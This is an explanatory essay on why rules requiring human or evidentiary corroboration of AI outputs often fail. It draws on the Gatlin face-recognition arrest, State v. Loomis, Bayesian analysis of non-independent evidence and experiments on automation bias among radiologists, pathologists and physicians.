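# Why requirements that AI output be corroborated often fail in practice

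## What corroboration rules require

A corroboration rule allows people to act on an AI system's output only if other evidence or a human judgment supports it. Police departments, lenders, hospitals and online platforms all work under such rules. A detective may follow up a face recognition match but needs something more before making an arrest. A lender in the European Union may compute a credit score but generally may not refuse a loan on the score alone. Corroboration, an idea much older than AI, is support for a claim from a second source. It makes the claim more credible because two witnesses who have never spoken to each other seldom make the same mistake.

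An AI system that sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful if someone catches them, and a corroboration rule gives someone that job. How well the rule works depends on where the second source comes from and what the checker does. In a case from St. Louis, Missouri, the police had such a rule and carried out a check, but it confirmed nothing.

### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard named Michael Feldman on a train platform outside St. Louis. Matthew Shute, the transit police detective on the case, studied the surveillance video, visited homeless shelters and called Feldman repeatedly, but Feldman had suffered a brain injury in the attack and remembered almost nothing. Months later, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), Shute turned to face recognition. He ran a still from the video, known as the probe image, against a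 regional database of more than 250,000 mugshots. The still was blurry, and the man in it wore a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned a candidate list, a ranked set of faces that resemble the probe image, and Shute built his case on one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene.

The city's policy required officers to treat results of this kind as "nonscientific" and not to make them "the sole basis for any decision". Shute did look for more evidence. In August 2021 officers showed a photo lineup of six men, including Gatlin, to Feldman, who told them he still remembered very little. A body camera recorded what happened next. Feldman discarded the photos one by one until he had two left, then put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to the other man. The detectives did not accept this answer. When Feldman wavered and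 brought Gatlin's photo back, Matthew Welle, a city detective, asked him to think about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing, and encouraged him to put his hands on the photos and picture both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and Welle had him circle and sign the photo.

That signature was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint six days later. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" but not how. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 cash bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the body-camera video and ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification. The detectives had brought in a third officer to run the lineup impartially, as protocol required, but the judge found that Welle had interfered by suggesting which photo showed their suspect.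 Shute testified at the hearing that he did not consider this a reliable way to identify a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Gatlin has since sued the agencies and officers, and ID Tech's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) describes an amended complaint that adds a product liability claim against Amazon Web Services. The company says its terms of service prohibit police from using the software in criminal investigations.

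The detectives could claim to have followed the policy because they had a witness as well as the match, so the match was not their sole basis. But the witness had almost no memory to draw on, saw Gatlin's face only because the software had returned it, and settled on it with a detective's help. If the software had listed a different, similar-looking man, the same procedure could easily have ended with the witness signing under that man's photo.

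### Three kinds of rule

Some corroboration rules require evidence beyond the AI output, some only prohibit relying on the output alone, and others require a person's judgment.

Police rules usually require further evidence. In a 2023 article for the NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, Clare Garvie reproduces the notice at the top of Michigan State Police face recognition reports: a match is "an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest". (Probable cause is the standard of suspicion American police must meet before arresting someone.) There is a decent argument for treating matches this way, since a poor lead does little harm if credible evidence follows. Police take leads from anonymous callers, and Garvie notes that some departments have even used psychics.

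Corroboration rules are hard to apply because an investigator has to know roughly how poor a lead is to know how much more evidence it needs. Facial recognition algorithms do very well in laboratory tests on clear photos, but in a police search the image is often bad and an officer picks one face from the candidate list. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told The Washington Post that nobody had independently tested the technology's accuracy under those conditions.

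The rules are just as unclear about what kind of evidence counts. The St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department's *Saint Louis Mugshot Recognition Technology* (2025), a plan that postdates Gatlin's case, treats a match as a lead and requires the investigator to have "other corroborating evidence" before an arrest, but it doesn't define that phrase. Under the plan, the officer who requested the search looks at the results and determines whether a positive identification is possible. An officer could take this as permission to compare two photos by eye and call the comparison corroboration. Some departments elsewhere seem to hold a similar view, since they told the Post that officers can determine for themselves whether two photos show the same person.

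Maryland's statute uses stricter wording, allowing police to establish probable cause with a face match only if "additional, independently obtained evidence" supports it. But the phrase is open to interpretation. The ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, wrote to the state police urging them to spell out what it covers, and argued that a photo lineup held after a face match should not count. The evidence against Gatlin would have failed the test on that reading, but passed on a looser one that treats a witness as independent because the witness is separate from the software.

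A "not solely" rule is weaker. It forbids decisions based on AI output alone, often without specifying what else is needed. The best-known example is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the regulation's own examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If a loan officer is added to that process, a human is involved whether the officer reads the whole file or approves whatever appears on the screen. European courts have had to consider how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated, and the question is still open.

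The St. Louis policy in Gatlin's case was also a "not solely" rule, and the lineup shows how little such a rule can require. Many police rules combine this wording with a statement that a match is a lead. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Facial Recognition* does so, and the US Department of Justice and Department of Homeland Security recommend the same combination to police across the country. The combination makes the warning more emphatic but doesn't specify what the further evidence must be.

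In medicine and content moderation, lawmakers have more often relied on a reviewer, a person who must check an AI output before or after it takes effect. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large and medium-sized platforms must decide users' complaints about removed posts "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, but the software keeps its exemption even if the doctor never does so.

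These provisions generally don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a case, what material to look at, or whether to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. A reviewer also differs from further evidence, because a reviewer may add no new facts. A moderator, for example, reads the same post that the classifier flagged. The reviewer can add another way of judging the same material, but this is useful only to the extent that the reviewer's mistakes differ from the machine's.

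### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Judges have faced the same problem in their own work. The leading early case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with a similar group. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He received consecutive sentences totaling six years of initial confinement.

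Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, in part because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. The court disagreed but limited how judges may use risk scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but never as "the determinative factor". They must also explain which other factors "independently support" the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial judge had given this explanation.

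Those other factors were only partly independent of the score. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, and the report on Loomis listed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Two of the judge's reasons, Loomis's history and his record under supervision, therefore overlapped heavily with the score's inputs, though the seriousness of the crime did not. If the file had contained an error, it could have made both the score and the judge's own assessment wrong.

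The trial judge also described the reverse relationship, explaining later that he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But a judge who has seen a high score cannot easily know what he would have thought without it. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor interviewed by ProPublica for a report that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, expected that a high score would in practice make a minimum sentence much less likely, whatever role the score officially had.

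According to the opinion, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections predicted that its staff would disagree with the risk assessment in about 10% of cases, which gives an idea of what a working check might look like. The tool's manual encouraged staff to override the assessment, meaning to depart from its output, where appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court expected judges to use similar discretion but gave no expected rate. As a safeguard, it relied on judges to explain their decisions in writing or aloud, but a judge can write a good explanation for a conclusion that a score suggested.

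### What the rules take for granted

All of these rules depend on two assumptions. One is that the second source is independent of the first, meaning that an error by the AI does not make the second source more likely to be wrong. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, federal investigators used face recognition and then gathered phone location data and social media posts. A phone's location does not depend on whether its owner resembles a man in a video. A lineup built around a face match is not independent, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit, and the witness has to judge that same resemblance.

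Two cognitive biases can also undermine a reviewer's independence. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output and discount information that contradicts it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a sign marking the street as closed. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on a later judgment. A shopper who sees a jacket marked down from $300 will probably guess that it is worth more than if the tag had shown only the sale price. The two biases call for different remedies. A reviewer with automation bias may hardly look at the contrary evidence, so one could try making them examine it. Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who looks carefully and in good faith, because the first answer has already shifted their starting point.

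The officers who passed over Feldman's first choice behaved as automation bias would predict, but it would be rash to conclude from a transcript that this was the cause. The judge thought the detective was overzealous about solving the crime, which could explain the behavior without automation bias. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, Wessler (2024) lists deference to computers, poor training, pressure to close cases and several other possible reasons why such warnings fail. He admits that nobody knows which of them is responsible.

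Corroboration rules also assume that the check takes place, and often it does not. The Post found that 15 of the 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused in November 2026 to dismiss a suit over such an arrest. St. Louis County police told the Post that they train officers to find corroborating evidence and require a supervisor to review cases in which face recognition helps lead to an arrest. The St. Louis Metropolitan Police Department keeps a permanent log of every search. Its 2025 plan requires the log to include who ran the search, the probe image, the reason, and the date and time. The list of required entries does not include corroborating evidence, so an auditor could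 read the whole log without learning whether anyone had looked for it.

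## What a second source adds, and how to measure its independence

Corroborating evidence can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, even when an investigator has honestly gone looking for it. The usual tool for working out its value is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability about how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out a version that uses odds:

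odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 40% chance of guilt means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a footprint turns up in 80% of cases where the suspect is guilty and 20% of cases where the suspect is innocent, its ratio is 4, and finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by 4. Evidence with a ratio of 1 turns up equally often whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so it doesn't change the odds.

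After an AI system has flagged someone, a second piece of evidence multiplies the odds of guilt again, this time by a likelihood ratio that depends on the first. This ratio is the probability of the second piece of evidence among guilty people the AI flags, divided by its probability among innocent people the AI flags. The ratio for suspects in general is correct only if the second source is independent of the AI.

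Courts have also made mistakes by assuming independence in other kinds of evidence. When Janet and Malcolm Collins stood trial for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, the prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the probabilities of several features of the robbers, including a man with a beard (1 in 10) and a man with a mustache (1 in 4). The product was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted them. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, noting that the features were not independent, since a man with a beard is more likely than other men to have a mustache. In Britain, the pediatrician Roy Meadow testified at the trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died. He calculated the chance that both had died of sudden infant death syndrome as 1 in 73 million by multiplying 1 in 8,543 by itself. But genes or a shared home may put both children of a family at risk. The jury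 convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

### A witness after a face match

The same error is easy to make with a face match and a witness. Suppose, using assumed numbers throughout, that the top face on a candidate list belongs to the culprit 40% of the time, which gives odds of 2:3. Police then show a photo lineup to a witness, who picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an unrelated innocent suspect 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 12. If the witness picks the suspect, multiplying the odds by 12 gives 8:1, or an 89% chance that the suspect is guilty.

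But an innocent man at the top of a candidate list is there because he looks like the culprit. If the witness picks such a man 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 and the odds of guilt are 1:1, a 50% chance.

In 100 searches of this kind, the top candidate is guilty in 40 and innocent in 60. The witness picks 24 of the 40 guilty men, whether or not the innocent men look like the culprit. If the innocent men bore no particular resemblance to the culprit, the witness would pick three of them, and 24 of the 27 identifications would be right. With lookalikes, the witness also picks 24 innocent men, so half of the 48 identifications are wrong.

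The 5% figure is realistic. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that witnesses in field studies picked a filler, a person known to be innocent, 24% of the time, which is about 5% for each of the five fillers in a six-photo lineup. The 40% figure is more of a guess, since it depends on how closely the software's wrong answers resemble the culprit, and a larger database tends to contain closer lookalikes. The ratio can fall further if the suspect stands out from the other photos. An experiment with 8,925 participants compared lineups of that kind with fair ones and found that they made witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects (*Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects*).

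The starting odds matter too, and police rarely know them. If the top candidate is the culprit 10% of the time, an identification with a likelihood ratio of 12 raises the chance of guilt to 57%, and one with a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 14%.

A witness who does not pick the suspect also provides evidence. In the example with lookalikes, the witness passes over 16 guilty men and 36 innocent ones, so the chance of guilt drops from 40% to 31%. A detective who keeps pressing a hesitant witness until she chooses the suspect, as happened with Feldman, loses this information. He also makes an identification nearly certain whether or not the suspect is guilty, which moves the likelihood ratio toward 1.

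Fitzgerald, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, compares face matches with fingerprint matches. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Similar fingerprints don't make two men look alike, so a witness who had seen the real bomber would have been about as likely to pick Mayfield as any other stranger. A witness picking the suspect from a lineup is therefore stronger evidence after a fingerprint match than after a face match, which selects for resemblance. For the same reason, a fingerprint is a better check on a face match than a witness's identification, which is usually a poor one. Draft guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which Fitzgerald reproduces, tells police not to corroborate a face match with an eyewitness identification alone.

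### Counting one resemblance three times

A case file may contain a face match, an examiner's opinion that the two photos show the same person, and a witness's choice from a lineup. Garvie points out that the algorithm and the officer who runs the search both select a face from a set of photos, much as an eyewitness does. All three results may reflect the same fact, that the suspect looks like the culprit, and giving each full weight as separate evidence counts that fact more than once.

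Shared resemblance can greatly reduce how much the examiner and the witness add. Suppose an examiner's approval would have a likelihood ratio of 9 if it were independent of the match, and a witness's choice a ratio of 12. Multiplying starting odds of 2:3 by both ratios gives 72:1, or a 99% chance of guilt. If the shared resemblance reduces each ratio to 1.5, the odds are only 3:2, or 60%. Even 60% may be too high, because the innocent men the examiner approves probably look more like the culprit than those the examiner rejects, and the witness is then more likely to pick them.

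Double counting can also happen within one person's judgment. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 adults to compare a probe image with three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, supposedly from the software but actually assigned at random. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the probe image on a seven-point scale, giving the candidate with the top score an average of 4.21, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. If the software's score has already influenced an examiner's impression of a face, an investigator who counts both is using the score twice.

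However, the scores did not affect whom participants identified as the culprit, and each candidate got about a third of the choices. Biographical details had a stronger effect. In a second task, the researchers described one randomly chosen candidate as having past convictions for similar crimes, and he received 51% of the identifications. The experiment tested members of the public, and because the two tasks used faces of different races, it cannot explain why the details mattered more than the scores. It also gives no likelihood ratio, because none of the candidates was the culprit. Stewart and Kukucka argue that even if a suspect's record leads an examiner to the right answer, the examiner's opinion adds nothing of its own, and a jury that hears about the record separately may count it twice.

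People also seem to find agreement persuasive when it carries no information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI model. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photos and one based on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed. Participants who could see that the verdicts agreed were still more likely to follow the advice. Seeing a disagreement made no detectable difference. Agreement between two analyses may well be informative in ordinary use, but these participants had no evidence that it was. Radiologists make a related mistake when they treat an AI's reading of a scan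 as separate from their own reading of the same scan.

### A reviewer who sometimes copies

The extreme case of dependence is a second source that simply repeats the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower will agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, however many followers there are. Goldman makes the same point about hearing a rumor from four people who all uncritically accepted the same story.

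Most reviewers of AI outputs are not so slavish, and a simple model covers the cases in between. Suppose the AI has flagged a case, and let d be the probability that the reviewer copies the AI, meaning that they confirm its answer without forming a judgment. Otherwise the reviewer judges the case, confirming it with probability s if the AI is right and with probability f if the AI is wrong. Overall, the reviewer confirms a true case with probability d + (1 − d)s and a false one with probability d + (1 − d)f. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is therefore:

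(d + (1 − d)s) / (d + (1 − d)f)

The reviewer in the table is fairly good, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The last column starts from the same 40% chance as the lineup example.

| Probability of copying (d) | Confirms a true case | Confirms a false case | Likelihood ratio | Chance the AI is right after a confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 4.79 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.73 | 54% |
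| 0.9 | 99% | 91% | 1.09 | 42% |

If a reviewer copies even one time in ten, their confirmation loses almost half of its likelihood ratio. The reviewer would have confirmed nearly all the true cases anyway, so copying mainly adds confirmations of false ones. At d = 0.9, the confirmation is almost worthless, even though the reviewer still judges one case in ten independently and as accurately as before.

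A rejection is equally strong evidence however often the reviewer copies. A reviewer who is copying never rejects anything, so each rejection reflects an actual judgment. With these numbers, a rejection divides the odds by nine, whatever the value of d. Copying does make rejections rarer, since the reviewer rejects 90% of false cases if they never copy and only 9% if they copy nine times in ten.

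The model makes copying equally likely in true and false cases. If reviewers instead copy mostly on hard cases, where the AI also makes most of its mistakes, a confirmation is worth less than the formula gives. It is worth more if reviewers copy only when an answer looks plausible and the AI's mistakes tend to look odd. Even reviewers who don't copy may not be independent of the AI, since a blurry photo can fool the software and a conscientious examiner in the same way. The f in the formula therefore has to be the rate at which reviewers confirm the AI's actual mistakes, which could be far higher than the rate at which they would confirm false cases picked at random.

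Coady disputes Goldman's conclusion in *When experts disagree*, arguing that the principle behind the guru and rumor examples is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A copier might add something, because if careful people choose their guru from among many, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. But this is little help to anyone relying on a corroboration rule. A loan officer or a content moderator seldom chooses the software, and even a well-informed choice of software does not help to identify which outputs are wrong.

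### How researchers measure reliance

An auditor cannot read d or f off a case file. Researchers estimate how much people depend on an AI by comparing their answers with the AI's and, where possible, with the truth. For numerical answers they often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (AI's answer − initial answer)

If a doctor first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the weight is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the AI's estimate, and undefined if their initial estimate was the same as the AI's.

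Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied this approach to 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again after a two-week break, this time with an AI's predictions. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. This is a fair amount of anchoring, since people in earlier research cited by the paper moved only about 30% of the way toward advice on average. But a weight near one half can be sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate. The weight measures how strongly the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate, not whether the estimate improved.

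Researchers need to know the correct answers to count how often people switch from right to wrong after seeing a mistaken AI answer, and from wrong to right after seeing a correct one. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumor cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 560 judgments made with AI, experts followed it from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. Yet the AI also brought their estimates closer to the true percentages on average, so an administrator's decision to approve the system could depend on which measure they used.

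The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 judgments. In many of those judgments, no harmful switch could occur because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so the rate among the remaining judgments must be higher. But experts sometimes change their minds about an image without any help. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches may have been ordinary inconsistency.

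*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes two newer measures that address the problem of the denominator. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer, counting only cases where they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep the right answer, counting only cases where they start out right and the AI is wrong. If relative self-reliance is 70%, people abandon a correct answer in 30% of those cases.

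Many studies also report simpler measures. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the AI's advice. The switch fraction, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it, is how often people change their initial answer to adopt that advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct, so a person who follows an excellent AI can score the same as one who follows a terrible AI.

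Almost all of these measures require an initial answer that the person gave before seeing the AI's. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies collected one, but many workplaces do not. If the AI's output is already on the screen when a moderator or claims examiner opens a case, nobody can calculate how much it influenced them. The laboratory findings also may not fully apply to workplaces, since 20 of the studies used novices.

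An organization can also measure independence without an initial answer, by inserting outputs it knows to be wrong into the normal stream of cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. This gives a direct estimate of how many of the AI's mistakes get through, and it may also keep reviewers alert. In the copying model, reviewers catch a share of errors equal to (1 − d)(1 − f). With f = 0.1, that is 90% if they never copy and 45% if they copy half the time. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or the organization will underestimate how many mistakes get through. It must also check how reviewers treat correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

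The used-car experiment came close to this design, since the AI was wrong in exactly a quarter of the trials. Participants caught between 35% and 44% of its errors, depending on how much information they saw. Across all conditions, they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, which gives an acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The advice they accepted was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for all the advice, so their approval added very little. Their final decisions were right in only 62% to 67% of trials, and they would have done better by accepting everything.

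### What a low override rate can hide

Organizations often have no planted errors and no record of initial answers, but they can usually count overrides. The override rate alone doesn't measure how good the AI is or how hard the reviewers are working.

Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 AI outputs and override 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. At the first agency, the AI made 20 mistakes and careful reviewers caught them all. At the second, the AI made 200 mistakes, and reviewers who approve nearly everything caught 20 and missed 180. To find this difference, someone would have to check the outputs that reviewers approved. Reading the overridden files would not reveal it, because all 40 overrides were justified, and neither would breaking the overrides down by office or month.

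A high override rate is no easier to interpret. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but about two thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice. With the plainest display, people overrode 35% of the advice and caught 44% of the AI's errors. With the most detailed display, they overrode 26% and caught 35% of the errors, yet their overall accuracy was five percentage points higher because they rejected less of the correct advice. Which display is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to make more accurate decisions overall or to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

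Even if staff at Wisconsin's Department of Corrections did disagree with about 10% of risk assessments, as the department predicted, that would not show that they had disagreed with the right ones. To find out, the department would need to check a sample of cases, including ones where staff agreed with the score, against a reliable answer.

In some fields the correct answer is hard to get. Police may never learn that a face match was wrong if the suspect pleads guilty. Content moderators apply rules that trained people interpret differently, so the accepted answer about a post is often a more senior moderator's opinion. In a hospital, by contrast, a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether the doctor or the AI was right.

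## How seeing an AI answer changes a doctor's judgment

American law on medical software assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it independently. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" of the software's advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the conditions for developers in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which dates from January 29 and replaced a version about three weeks old.

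FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built the algorithm and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. Developers may satisfy the law in other ways, but software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. FDA regulates a program that predicts a cardiac event in the next 24 hours, but does not intend to regulate one that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions.

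The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for this line, saying that people rely on software more when they are short of time. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them to.

Nearly all of this concerns the software and its labeling rather than the doctor's review. Most of the evidence on whether a review that starts from the AI's answer is still independent comes from radiology and pathology. The exemption doesn't cover the tools in those experiments, because software that analyzes medical images is still a regulated device, but the experiments are a good test of the assumption behind the exemption. A radiologist checking an AI's reading of a mammogram has the same image the software analyzed and years of training in reading mammograms. If she struggles to judge the AI's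 answer independently, a doctor who has only a summary of how an algorithm works will probably struggle too.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In a 2023 experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

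| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases might conclude that a novice could supervise the AI as well as an expert. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group did better than the other two but still gave the correct rating less than half the time.

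The drop from 82% to 45.5% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images alone, and part of the gap probably comes from right suggestions improving their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Nearly a third of the suggestions after the training set were wrong, and it is hard to know which way this affected the results, since radiologists may become suspicious when they see many errors but have little reason to look for errors when they see very few.

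Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, compared how ten readers from Britain's national breast screening program read mammograms with and without a commercial AI product. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without the AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the AI marking suspicious regions and giving each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked wrongly.

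On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers caught, fell from 71% (about ten cancers) without the AI to 39% (five or six) with it. In the copying model, this is roughly equivalent to readers accepting the AI's answer without judging the case about 45% of the time, though they may instead have looked at every image a little less critically. The same readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier without the AI, so the drop can't be explained by the cancers being impossible to see. All the readers worked without the AI first, and this order could have had some effect, although a second look at an image would ordinarily help.

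Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less with the AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumor and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, but eye tracking cannot show this because it records only where the eyes rest.

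The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Working alone, the median reader correctly cleared only 21% of the 14 healthy women. With the AI's wrong marks on the screen, the figure rose to 39%. It would have fallen if readers had simply deferred to the AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes the result as a sign that radiologists are reasonably skeptical of what AI flags. But readers may have been following the AI here too, by taking low scores as reassurance. In one case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI had marked three regions on a healthy woman's mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, and only two did so with the AI.

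The experiment had only ten readers, who had little experience with AI, and it tested one company's product. Errors were also far more common than they would be in a screening clinic. Even so, the readers did worse on cancers that the AI failed to mark, which are the kind of case a hospital keeps a human reader to catch.

### Partial shifts and planted errors

An experiment that records only whether a radiologist recalls a patient can miss a smaller shift in her opinion. Rosbach and colleagues could measure both decisions and smaller shifts because their pathology experts estimated percentages of tumor cells. If an expert first estimates 60%, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 50%, her estimate has moved halfway toward the AI's. This is anchoring, but her estimate has not crossed the 25% threshold, so the shift does not count toward the automation bias rate. The researchers found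 anchoring even when the AI's prediction was poor, though it was weaker than when the prediction was accurate. The experts seem to have noticed bad advice without being able to disregard it completely.

The experiment also tested the FDA's idea that time pressure makes people rely on software. For half of the images, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds. They made 19 harmful switches in 280 judgments both with and without the countdown. But under time pressure, the weight of the AI's prediction in their final estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the average error in the harmful switches rose from 19 percentage points to 28. The comparison of errors is tentative because it rests on 19 cases in each group. The countdown is also a crude imitation of a pathologist's working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

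Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less, which fits the mammography results. But experts relied on it more in the judgments they felt surer about, and their average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.30 when they worked alone to 3.64 with the AI. A pathologist who reports that she checked a prediction carefully and feels certain about it may feel that way partly because she saw the prediction.

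Doctors who work from written records rather than images are closer to the ones Congress had in mind when it wrote the exemption. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o along with ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

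The physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those with flawed advice. Their average scores on a broader measure of reasoning quality were 84.9% and 73.3%. These differences understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group had no errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct first-choice diagnoses on the other three cases must have been about 29 percentage points. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

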